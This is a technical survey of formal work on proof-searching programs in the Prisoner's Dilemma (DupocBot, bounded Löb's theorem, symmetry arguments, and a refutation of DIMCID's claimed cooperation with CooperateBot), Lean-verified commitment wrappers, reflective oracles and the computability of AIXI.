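### A proof system that charges for every symbol

Critch and colleagues leave the proof system open and list what it must be able to do. Duclaux and colleagues fix one, called S. It extends Peano arithmetic with two constants, $c_C$ for cooperation and $c_D$ for defection, and an axiom about them:

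$$(c_C=0\wedge c_D=1)\ \vee\ (c_C=1\wedge c_D=0)$$

S can therefore prove that the actions are the numbers 0 and 1, but not which is which. The same sentence with the two constants swapped is also an axiom, although it adds no information.

A proof in S is a tree, in a format that comes from the Foundation library. Each node holds a finite set of formulas and claims that at least one of them is true. The length of a proof *d* is

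$$|d|=\sum_{\text{nodes }n}\bigl(1+|\Gamma_n|\bigr)+\sum_{\exists\text{-steps}}|t|$$

where $|\Gamma_n|$ is the number of symbols at node *n*, and $|t|$ is the number of symbols in the example *t* that proves an existence claim. Any number serves as an example for a claim such as "there is an *x* with 0 = 0", so without the second sum infinitely many proofs could have the same length. With it, only finitely many proofs have length at most *k*, and some number *B*(*k*) is larger than all their codes. The bounded box is then an ordinary formula of arithmetic:

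$$\Box_k\varphi\;:=\;\exists d<B(k)\ \bigl(d\text{ codes a proof of }\varphi\ \wedge\ |d|\le k\bigr)$$

By this measure, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so the notation for numbers matters. DupocBot's hypothesis mentions DupocBot, and therefore *k*. If writing *k* took *k* symbols, the hypothesis would be longer than *k*, no proof of it would fit within the budget, and DupocBot would defect against everyone, whatever the budget. S avoids this by using binary numerals, which need only about log *k* symbols.

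Three statements about a failed search are easy to confuse: that φ has no proof of length at most *k*, that "not φ" has such a proof, and that S can *prove* that φ has no such proof. Since S proves only true sentences, the second and third each imply the first. The first does not imply that either of the others holds with a proof of length at most *k*, and the outcome of some matches depends on this difference.

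### Two copies of DupocBot

When DupocBot plays against itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, and around 95% predicted defection. The usual argument was that a proof of cooperation would have to show that one copy proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof could do.

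Bounded Löb refutes this argument. Let φ(*k*) be a formula about a number *k*, and suppose that, for all *k* above some number,

$$\vdash\ \Box_k\varphi(k)\to\varphi(k)$$

where ⊢ means that S has a single proof covering all these *k*. Then for all large enough *k*, φ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k*. For DupocBot, φ(*k*) is "DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with itself". If φ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k*, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the assumption holds. The theorem then implies that the proof exists, and both copies cooperate.

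The proof of bounded Löb follows the nine steps of the ordinary one, but keeps track of lengths. It uses an intermediate budget *g*, much larger than log *k* and much smaller than *k*. Critch's parametric diagonal lemma, which allows fixed points with a free variable, supplies a formula Ψ with

$$\vdash\ \forall k\;\bigl[\Psi(k)\leftrightarrow(\Box_g\Psi(k)\to\varphi(k))\bigr]$$

In outline:

1. Suppose that Ψ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *g*. Adding the fixed point for this particular *k* costs about log *k* symbols and gives a proof of □<sub>g</sub>Ψ(*k*) → φ(*k*).
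2. S can check the proof of Ψ(*k*) and thereby prove □<sub>g</sub>Ψ(*k*). Let *P*(*g*) be the length this takes.
3. Together, these give a proof of φ(*k*) with a length of about *g* + *P*(*g*) + log *k*. For large *k* this is less than *k*, so □<sub>k</sub>φ(*k*) holds, and φ(*k*) follows by assumption.
4. S can carry out this reasoning for all large *k* at once. So it proves □<sub>g</sub>Ψ(*k*) → φ(*k*), which is equivalent to Ψ(*k*), in one proof of fixed length.
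5. Applying that proof to a particular *k* costs about log *k* symbols, which is less than *g*. So □<sub>g</sub>Ψ(*k*) holds too, and S gets a proof of φ(*k*) that fits within *k*.

The second step is bounded inner necessitation, which took up most of the formalization. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof of length *n* can be checked by a proof of length at most a constant times *n*. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound, a polynomial in *n* of degree 16, in about 96,000 lines of Lean. The weaker bound is enough because the only proofs that need checking in the argument have length a power of log *k*. Duclaux and colleagues first proved bounded Löb and DupocBot's self-cooperation with inner necessitation as a hypothesis, so both theorems would have been vacuous if it had been false for S.

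A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how much the weaker bound raises the budget this argument requires. Suppose that *g* is (log₂ *k*)² and ignore everything except *P*(*g*). If *P*(*g*) is 10*g*, the proof fits within the budget once *k* reaches about a thousand. If *P*(*g*) is $g^{16}$, the proof fits only when $(\log_2 k)^{32}<k$, which for large *k* means *k* above $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. DupocBot may well start cooperating with itself at a far lower budget, but this argument couldn't show it. The published theorem establishes only that some threshold exists.

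### A proof and its mirror image

By the same theorem, two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot, which cooperates by default, seems nicer than DupocBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two play each other, and listed this as an open problem.

Critch and colleagues point out a gap in the obvious argument that DupocBot defects and the other program cooperates. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they must play opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging C and D in a program doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that the program calls.

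Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by making the proof system symmetric too. Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout any proof in S gives a valid proof of the mirrored sentence, because the logical rules still apply, the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't mention the constants, and the action axiom turns into its other version, which is also an axiom. The new proof has the same length as the original because every symbol has length one.

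Arithmetic can refer to a program only through a number, which creates one remaining obstacle. Exchanging the constants $c_C$ and $c_D$ should turn "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" into its mirror image, "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". If the sentence contained the programs' codes as plain numerals, the exchange would leave them unchanged and produce "CupodBot defects against DupocBot". Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to both programs through one shared code, the smaller of their two codes. A program's name is a term that rebuilds the program from the shared code by filling in its actions, in the order $c_C, c_D$ for one program and $c_D, c_C$ for the other, so exchanging the constants turns each name into the other.

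The rest is an induction on how a match runs. Whenever a program searches for a proof, its mirror image searches for a proof of the mirrored sentence with the same budget, so the two searches succeed or fail together. So if two programs play *a* and *b*, their mirror images play the opposites of *a* and *b*. DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images of each other, so mirroring their match only swaps the players, and *b* must be the opposite of *a*. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

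This holds at every budget. Both programs play their default actions, so both searches fail, even though both hypotheses, that CupodBot cooperates and that DupocBot defects, are true. S can prove each of these facts by ruling out all the short proofs one at a time, but any proof of either fact in S is longer than *k* symbols.

### If cooperation were simply 0

A simpler encoding, with the numeral 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, would preserve most results. DupocBot would still never cooperate with a defector, because the proof system is sound. With large budgets, it would still cooperate with CooperateBot and with itself, because neither proof swaps the two actions.

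The transposition argument would fail, because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a proof turns 0 + 1 = 1 into 1 + 0 = 0, which is false. Without the symmetry, we can rule out only the outcome where DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Both might cooperate if DupocBot found a short proof that CupodBot's search fails, or both might defect if CupodBot found a short proof that DupocBot's search fails. It seems unlikely that either proof is short enough, but this is unproven.

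An approximate symmetry wouldn't help either. If S had the action axiom in one order only, the mirror image of a proof that uses it would need a few extra steps to derive the other order. If the original proof had exactly *k* symbols, its mirror image might then be too long, and one search could succeed while the other failed. The same could happen if proof length in S were measured in letters and the constants were spelled "cooperate" and "defect", which have nine and six letters.

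Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim to have solved the problem only for S. Their encoding is reasonable because the programs never refer to payoffs and so treat C and D only as labels. But hardly any proof checker designed for another purpose would be this symmetric, and the conjecture remains open for less symmetric ones.

### A published example that was wrong

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects if DIMCID cooperates. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. They state in a footnote that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other.

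Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID, given a large enough budget, defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Let *p* be "DIMCID defects" and *q* be "its opponent defects". DIMCID's hypothesis is "if not *p*, then *q*". In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the hypothesis follows from *p* alone. One more step therefore turns a proof of *p* into a proof of the hypothesis, and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. This gives □*p* → *p* without using the opponent's code, and by bounded Löb DIMCID defects.

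The extra step adds a few symbols to the proof, so the budget must leave room for them. Critch and colleagues do this in similar proofs by applying the theorem with a budget of *k*/2. They use nearly the same argument to show that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot, but apparently didn't notice that it works for every opponent.

A related program, CIMCIC, avoids this problem. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When its search succeeds, it cooperates, so the "if" part is true and the opponent must cooperate too. When DIMCID's search succeeds, it defects, which makes the "if" part of its own statement false, so the proof doesn't establish what the opponent would have done.

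The refutation also settles another of the open problems, DupocBot against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and therefore defects too.

### Proving that another search failed

The library contains outcomes for twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes for 69 of these pairs. The other nine depend on whether S has a short proof that a search fails.

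One of the nine is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot should then cooperate too, but only if it can prove within its own budget that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails.

S can't always prove, within the same length limit, that a search has failed. For example, a program might search for a proof of length at most *k* that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So it defects, but S has no proof of this of length at most *k*. If S could always prove within that limit that a search had failed, it would have such a proof.

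For DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on how briefly S can prove its own consistency up to a given proof length. If S contained a contradiction, it could prove any sentence in a few more symbols. A proof that some search up to length *k* fails is therefore roughly a proof that S has no contradiction of length up to about *k*. Let Con(*n*) be the sentence "no proof of length at most *n* ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(*n*) for each particular *n*, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Friedman and Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some positive ε. DupocBot could not use a proof of about 2*n* symbols, and as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether about *n* symbols are enough.

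For each of the nine pairs, the library instead proves two conditional statements. If DupocBot's hypothesis has a proof of length at most *k*, DupocBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates. The difficulty arises because both programs have the same budget. If DupocBot's budget were sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's, it could find a proof that goes through all of CupodTrollBot's candidate proofs one by one, and would cooperate.

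The same problem affects PrudentBot, whose self-cooperation was one of the main results about unbounded modal agents. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a bounded version exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot only if certain proofs showing that a search fails are short enough. Otherwise, both matches end in mutual defection.

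Duclaux and colleagues analyze populations of programs twice, first assuming that none of the critical proofs fits, then assuming that they all do. In their simulations with eight of the programs, a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Of 1,000 populations that started as random mixtures, all ended in full cooperation under the first assumption, and 959 did under the second.

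### What a reader still has to check

The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure, and language models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. The kernel checks the proofs, which leaves the trusted base. The paper lists ten definitions on which every result rests:

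| Definition | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | the symbols and axioms of S |
| Proof length | the cost of each symbol |
| Box | how arithmetic expresses "has a proof of length at most *k*" |
| Program codes | which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | how a sentence refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | how a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
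| Templates | how a hypothesis with open places becomes a formula |
| Guard | the exact sentence that a search tries to prove |
| Substitution | which players `self` and `opp` stand for inside a simulation |
| Evaluator | which action a program plays |

A reader also has to trust the Foundation library, and to read the code of the programs in any match they care about. A small mistake in either place could go unnoticed. The following program, which appears in no published source, is DupocBot with two words exchanged:

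```lean
def gullible (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .self .opp .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)
```

`gullible` cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates. Against a copy of itself, this is the same hypothesis as DupocBot's, so the self-cooperation theorem still holds, with the same proof. But by bounded Löb, `gullible` with a large budget cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot. DupocBot would behave the same way if its guard were defined with the players in the wrong order. The self-cooperation theorem would still be true, and only a match against a defector would reveal the error.

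### Theorems about programs that nobody runs

All these searches are finite, so a computer could run DupocBot in principle, but in practice there are far too many candidate proofs. Critch and colleagues write out a search in Python that tries every string of Python's 100 printable characters. Searching for proofs of just 50 characters would take $10^{100}$ attempts. Duclaux and colleagues therefore establish every outcome by proof instead of running the programs.

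A practical DupocBot would need a better search. Critch and colleagues note that two players who tried the known proof of self-cooperation first would cooperate within a fraction of a second, since bounded Löb doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries proofs. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run DupocBot with a heuristic search, and ask how different the two players' code could be if they are still to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues address some open problems, but not this one.

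### Nine programs and an automated prover

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, also describes a Lean formalization of programs that search for bounded proofs about each other. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, and people wrote the original proofs of the outcomes by hand. A pipeline built on language models then automatically reproved 40 of the 45 theorems. The pipeline can also start from a plain English description of a strategy, but then somebody has to check that the resulting program matches it.

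Both projects compute the equilibria of the game in which people choose programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both claim to be the first formalization of their kind. Duclaux and colleagues don't cite the workshop paper, so it is unclear whether that paper reports an earlier stage of their project or separate work.

### A binding wrapper instead of source code

Most agents can't read each other's source code, and proofs about the behaviour of a large neural network are infeasible. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean to formalize a different way for agents to cooperate. Each agent declares to a shared wrapper whether it will cooperate, and the declaration is binding.

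The theorems concern the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is best if everyone cooperates but risky otherwise. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both cooperate, a hunter who cooperates alone gets 0, and a hunter who defects always gets 3. These numbers and the exact rule used here are only illustrative. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should defect, because defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields an average of 2. Now suppose a wrapper makes both hunters cooperate if both declare that they will, and makes both defect otherwise. Declaring cooperation then yields 4 if the other hunter also declares it and 3 otherwise, while declaring defection always yields 3, so declaring cooperation is never worse and sometimes better. Ondras proves this for every two-player game with the Stag Hunt's ordering of payoffs, and extends it to games with more players.

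This avoids proof searches, budgets and Löb's theorem. The same rule would even produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it makes exploitation impossible. All the difficulty is now in the assumption that agents can't break their declarations.

Ondras states the assumption as a Lean typeclass called `TrustedOracle`, which lists requirements that any source of declarations must provably meet, including that its reports are truthful. He gives one example that meets the requirements, so the theorems that assume them aren't vacuous, and one that doesn't, so the requirements aren't trivial. The `#print axioms` command can't check either point, because `TrustedOracle` is a hypothesis rather than an axiom. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a similar wrapper and uses the command in an automatic check that covers all 56 Lean declarations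 and stops the build if any starts to depend on a new axiom.

Whether a real system meets the requirements depends on hardware and institutions. Ondras only sketches how secure processors and digital credentials might supply declarations that agents could trust.

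## Reflective oracles, and what an agent may ask one

DupocBot always halts because it limits the length of the proofs it considers. Theories of idealised agents usually drop such limits and give the agent an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult even if it cannot compute them itself. An agent may need an oracle to model others as powerful as itself. AIXI, for example, is uncomputable, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

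### Oracles as functions and as axioms

The easiest encoding passes the oracle to the agent as an argument. (The Lean examples in this section come from no published source.)

```lean
def modest (O : ℕ → Bool) (h : ℕ) : Bool := O h

open Classical in
noncomputable def greedy (O : ℕ → Bool) (_ : ℕ) : Bool :=
  decide (∃ n, O n = true)
```

Both agents take an oracle `O`, which answers yes or no to each numbered question, and a history `h`, and return an action. `modest` asks question `h` and acts on the answer. `greedy` acts on whether the oracle would answer yes to at least one question, and finding that out could take infinitely many questions. The two agents have the same type, so a theorem about all agents of this type also covers agents that no machine with an oracle could imitate.

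A theorem might instead concern one particular oracle, such as the function that decides which programs halt. No program computes this function, but classical logic defines it anyway:

```lean
open Nat.Partrec (Code)

open Classical in
noncomputable def halts (c : Code) : Bool :=
  decide (c.eval 0).Dom
```

`halts c` is true if the code `c` halts on input 0. Any Lean function can call it without taking it as an argument, so the type `ℕ → Bool` contains every policy that uses it. Agents with and without the oracle therefore have the same type, and a theorem about "every policy" applies to both.

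Somebody could also add the oracle as an axiom, and there are two natural ways to write it:

```lean
axiom decider : ∃ f : Code → Bool, ∀ c, f c = true ↔ (c.eval 0).Dom
axiom program : ComputablePred fun c : Code => (c.eval 0).Dom

theorem disaster : False := ComputablePred.halting_problem 0 program
```

`decider` is the statement that some function gives the right answer for every code. It adds nothing, because `halts` is such a function. `program` is the stronger statement that some *program* gives the right answers. Mathlib contains a proof that no such program exists, so `disaster` derives a contradiction in one line. In Rocq without extra axioms, `decider` is a real assumption, and it contradicts Church's thesis.

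### Computability relative to an oracle

A better encoding adds the oracle to the operations that programs are built from. Mathlib's *Oracle computability* defines `RecursiveIn O f` to mean that the function `f` can be built from the eight operations behind `Code` and the oracles in the set `O`. If `O` is empty, this is ordinary partial recursiveness.

A statement of this kind means little unless the set `O` is fixed in advance. Every function is recursive in itself, so "AIXI is computable relative to some oracle" is trivially true.

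The predicate doesn't exclude `greedy` either. For any fixed oracle, `greedy` returns the same action on every history, and every constant function is computable. But no single machine can compute `greedy` for *all* oracles. If a program returned "no" after an oracle answered no to its first million questions, it would be wrong for an oracle that gives those same answers but answers yes to some question the program didn't ask. To state this, we need to represent oracle programs as data, so that one program can run with different oracles.

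Mathlib's file has no such datatype. *Effectivizing Lusin's Theorem*, a separate Lean project, defines codes for oracle programs and an evaluator for them. Park also has codes, in the library where he proved the Kleene–Post theorem, that there are two oracles neither of which can be computed from the other. Duve, who has written an encoding for Mathlib's more general definition, worried about duplicating the existing code for ordinary programs. Redefining ordinary computability as computability relative to no oracles would avoid this, but he expected it to require a large refactor.

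Cryptographers also need programs that make queries, and *VCVio*, a Lean framework for security proofs, has its own representation of oracles for them.

In Rocq, *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (2023) takes the synthetic approach and represents an oracle computation as a function of the oracle, without codes. To exclude functions like `greedy`, it requires sequential continuity, meaning that the computation must reach its answer through a finite sequence of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. It proves that if one program with oracle *q* can confirm membership in a set, and another can confirm non-membership, then *q* suffices to decide the set.

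Mathlib's oracles may be partial functions, so they may never answer. In February 2026, Park said this made the library's definition of Turing degrees incorrect. Turing degrees compare how hard functions are to compute, and the standard definition compares only total functions because an oracle is supposed to answer in finite time. Duve thought the definition was merely misnamed, and Carneiro preferred to keep the general version and let users restrict it. As of April 2026, Mathlib's *Turing degrees* still used partial functions.

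An agent's designer could easily mistake a partial recursive oracle for a halting oracle. Suppose the oracle returns 1 if a code halts and gives no answer otherwise. An ordinary program can do the same by running the code and returning 1 if it halts. Mathlib contains a proof that partial recursive oracles add no computational power, so an agent with this oracle can compute only what an ordinary program can.

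### Predicting an equal

A true halting oracle doesn't let equally powerful agents predict each other either. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to explain the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's source code. If each could predict the other, whichever player was going to lose would switch.

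A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program. But its opponent has the oracle too, and the oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use one. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the first oracle, but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead define an oracle that answers questions about machines that consult *that same oracle*. The machines can toss coins, so a question has the form "does machine *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where *p* is a rational number. Write $O(M,p)$ for the answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $M^O$ for the output of *M* when it runs with the oracle. For machines that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1, the oracle is *reflective* if

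$$P(M^O=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ P(O(M,p)=1)=1$$

$$P(M^O=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ P(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way, or at random. When a machine asks the same question twice, the two answers are independent.

### The machine that does the opposite

Consider a machine *M* that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. It can ask about itself by Kleene's theorem. In Lean:

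```lean
structure Reflective {M : Type} (prob : M → ℝ)
    (O : M → ℚ → ℝ) : Prop where
  above : ∀ m (p : ℚ), (p : ℝ) < prob m → O m p = 1
  below : ∀ m (p : ℚ), prob m < (p : ℝ) → O m p = 0

theorem half {M : Type} {prob : M → ℝ} {O : M → ℚ → ℝ}
    (R : Reflective prob O) (m : M)
    (opposite : prob m = 1 - O m (1/2)) : O m (1/2) = 1/2 := by
  have hi := R.above m (1/2)
  have lo := R.below m (1/2)
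  push_cast at hi lo
  rcases lt_trichotomy (prob m) (1/2) with h | h | h
  · linarith [lo h]
  · linarith
  · linarith [hi h]
```

`prob m` is the probability that machine `m` outputs 1, and `O m p` is the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question about `m` and `p`. The two fields of `Reflective` are the two conditions above. The hypothesis `opposite` is that `m` outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers no.

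The proof is by cases. If `m` outputs 1 with probability below one half, the oracle must answer no, so `m` always outputs 1, a contradiction. If the probability is above one half, the oracle must answer yes, so `m` never outputs 1, again a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and so must the probability that the oracle answers yes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this holds for every reflective oracle.

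So no reflective oracle is deterministic. This is easy to get wrong in Lean, because the obvious type for something that answers yes or no is `M → ℚ → Bool`. A Lean function always returns the same value for the same argument, so no oracle of this type is reflective if `M` includes the opposite machine. Any theorem that assumed a reflective oracle of this type would then be vacuous, so one could even prove that both players win at Matching Pennies. The oracle has to return a probability instead. Mathlib's `RecursiveIn` has the same limitation, because its oracles can't answer at random.

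### Choosing an action with one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to build an agent that maximises expected utility without simulating anyone. Suppose that it has two actions, 0 and 1, and that $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a machine *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and takes the action $O(E,\tfrac12)$. The probability exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes the better action.

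One of their examples pays \$20 for action 0 and \$15 for action 1. If these have utilities of 1 and 0.75 (numbers chosen here for illustration), *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The environment may contain other agents of the same kind without causing an infinite regress, because each agent asks only one question about its machine and never runs the machine.

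In Matching Pennies, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player's machine outputs 1 with probability *q*, and the second player's with probability 1 − *p*. So the first player must choose heads if *q* is above one half and tails if it is below, while the second must choose tails if *p* is above one half and heads if it is below. The only solution is $p=q=\tfrac12$, the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game arises from some reflective oracle.

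The oracle therefore also determines *which* equilibrium they play. Take the two strangers from the section on classical choice, who win if they name the same side of a coin. With one reflective oracle both say heads, with another both say tails, and with a third each says heads half the time. If they coordinate, it is because they consult the same oracle, much as the earlier pair relied on the same choice function. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of one mind.

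### Why a reflective oracle exists

For the opposite machine, let *x* be the probability that the oracle says yes. If *x* is below one half, the definition requires the oracle to say yes, so the only permitted value is 1. If *x* is above one half, the only permitted value is 0. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, so *x* = one half satisfies the definition. Without randomization, only 0 and 1 would be permitted at one half, so no value of *x* would satisfy it.

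The general proof does this for all machines at once:

1. Describe a candidate oracle by two infinite tables. `query(M, p)` is the probability that the oracle answers yes, and `eval(M)` is the probability that *M* outputs 1. A machine's description includes the contents of its tapes, so after one step it counts as another machine.
2. For each pair of tables, determine which new tables are permitted. The new `query(M, p)` must be 1 if `eval(M)` is above *p* and 0 if it is below, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The new `eval(M)` comes from looking one step ahead. If *M* consults the oracle, which says yes with probability *q*, and becomes *N* after a no and *N′* after a yes, the new value is (1 − *q*) · `eval(N)` + *q* · `eval(N′)`.
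3. Find a pair of tables that is among its own permitted successors. The Kakutani–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one.
4. Show by induction on the number of steps that, in this pair, `eval(M)` lies between the probability that *M* outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0. For a machine that always halts with one of these outputs, the two bounds are equal, so the oracle is reflective.

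A mechanized version would need:

- a datatype of machines that toss coins and consult an oracle, with a function that performs one step
- the probability of each output, as a limit over the number of steps
- the space of all pairs of tables, with proofs that it is convex and compact and lies in a locally convex vector space
- a proof that each set of permitted successors is non-empty, closed and convex
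- a proof that permission survives limits: if a sequence of pairs converges, and so do permitted successors of its members, then the limit of the successors is a permitted successor of the limit
- the Kakutani–Fan theorem itself

Wyeth and colleagues also check that the space is metrizable, so that the arguments about limits can use ordinary sequences.

If a Lean user then used classical choice to extract an oracle from the existence proof, nothing would determine which equilibrium the oracle selects. Theorems about the resulting agents would have to hold for every reflective oracle, or include any extra property of the oracle as an explicit hypothesis.

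A smaller project could avoid infinite tables by using a finite set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider *n* questions about machines that each ask at most *B* questions, all from the same set. They show that a Nash equilibrium of a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players gives an oracle for these questions. The game for the opposite machine has three players. This version is constructive, since any algorithm that finds the equilibrium also finds the oracle.

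### What the oracle says about machines that never halt

The full definition also covers machines that may run forever, and it lets the oracle assign the probability that they never halt to some output. If a machine never halts, the oracle may assign any probabilities to its outputs. These probabilities are like junk values, except that other machines can read them and act on them.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, and a machine that never halts, some reflective oracle reports exactly that distribution as the machine's output. Another machine can then recover the distribution by querying the oracle at higher and lower thresholds. So every policy is computable with a reflective oracle if the oracle may depend on the policy. A formal theorem should therefore fix the oracle first or hold for all reflective oracles.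 A policy whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any desired precision meets this stricter requirement, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other policy does.

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*: a program can make an endless series of guesses that converge to the right answer, though there is no way to tell how close a guess is. The program lists all questions in order. At stage *k* it answers the first *k* with multiples of $2^{-k}$, runs the machines they concern for *k* steps to look for inconsistencies, and backtracks if it can't extend its answers. It backtracks to each stage only finitely often, so its answers converge. The argument still relies on the fixed-point theorem, because it needs a reflective oracle to exist to show that the search never runs out of candidates.

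### How uncomputable AIXI is

Limit-computable functions are the ones that a program with an ordinary halting oracle can compute. They are also the hardest functions that a program without an oracle can approach in the limit, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that Solomonoff's method of prediction is limit-computable. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't, so even a program with a halting oracle couldn't compute it.

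Ties cause part of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, improving estimates may keep changing which one ranks first, so a program never settles on one. An agent that switches only when another action is ahead by a clear margin eventually stops switching. Leike and Hutter's main positive result is a limit-computable version of AIXI whose expected reward is within any chosen margin ε of the best possible.

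In Lean, one could state the negative result with Mathlib's `ComputableIn`, the version of `RecursiveIn` for total functions, using `halts` as the oracle. With the partial "halting oracle" described above, the statement would still be true but would mean only that AIXI is uncomputable.

### Agents inside their own hypotheses

AIXI's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than any it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter had to treat joint AIXI's actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They also have trouble turning a predictor of whole histories into a model of the environment. The predictor's probabilities are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approach them from below. The probability of the next percept is one such number divided by another, and the estimate of this quotient may fall when the estimate of the denominator rises. The model therefore may not be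 lower semicomputable, and a formalization couldn't assume that it belongs to the same class as the predictor.

Normalizing joint AIXI's predictions partly repairs its failure. The probabilities it gives to possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Dividing them by their sum makes the probability given to the correct percept tend to 1 in every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

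Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses include machines with a reflective oracle. Such a machine can compute the agent, so the agent is among the things it can predict. With a limit-computable oracle, reflective AIXI can be approximated in the limit, unlike exact AIXI. They say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself, because its computing power is still unlimited.

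Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and let the agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, which generate its actions as well as its percepts. The agent then has to predict itself. They extend reflective oracles to this setting and also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor (RUI):

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
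|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this machine output 1 with probability above *p*? | Does the shared predictor give this next bit a probability above *p*? |
| Machines that may never halt | the oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily | the missing probability doesn't count |
| Initial beliefs | agents can differ | all agents share the same ones |
| Planning | unlimited | a limited number of steps ahead |

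The RUI oracle's questions contain only strings and numbers, so it looks easier to encode. But its predictor is a weighted average over all machines that consult the oracle, so a reader would have to check the list of machines and their weights as part of the trusted base.

Neither oracle determines how an agent should choose, so a formalization has to define the agent's decision rule separately. Suppose two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect, because they compare their own actions while holding the other player's action fixed. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate, because they treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

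### What has been mechanized

Nobody appears to have published a Lean version of reflective oracles. The existing Lean and Rocq work on relative computability covers oracles without randomness. Formalizing Leike and Hutter's result would also require a definition of AIXI.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) mechanized a "reflection principle" in the proof assistant HOL4, but it concerns proofs rather than oracles. It connects what is provable in a formal copy of higher-order logic with what is true outside the copy, and it assumes that a very large infinite set exists.

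A theorem in the appendix of the paper by Wyeth and colleagues constructs a machine *without* an oracle, but the proof starts from an approximation computed with one. A post announcing the paper, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, corrects this small error by deleting the mention of the oracle. A proof assistant such as Lean would catch this kind of error, because a proof that the approximation is `ComputableIn` some oracle would not type-check where the theorem requires `Computable`.

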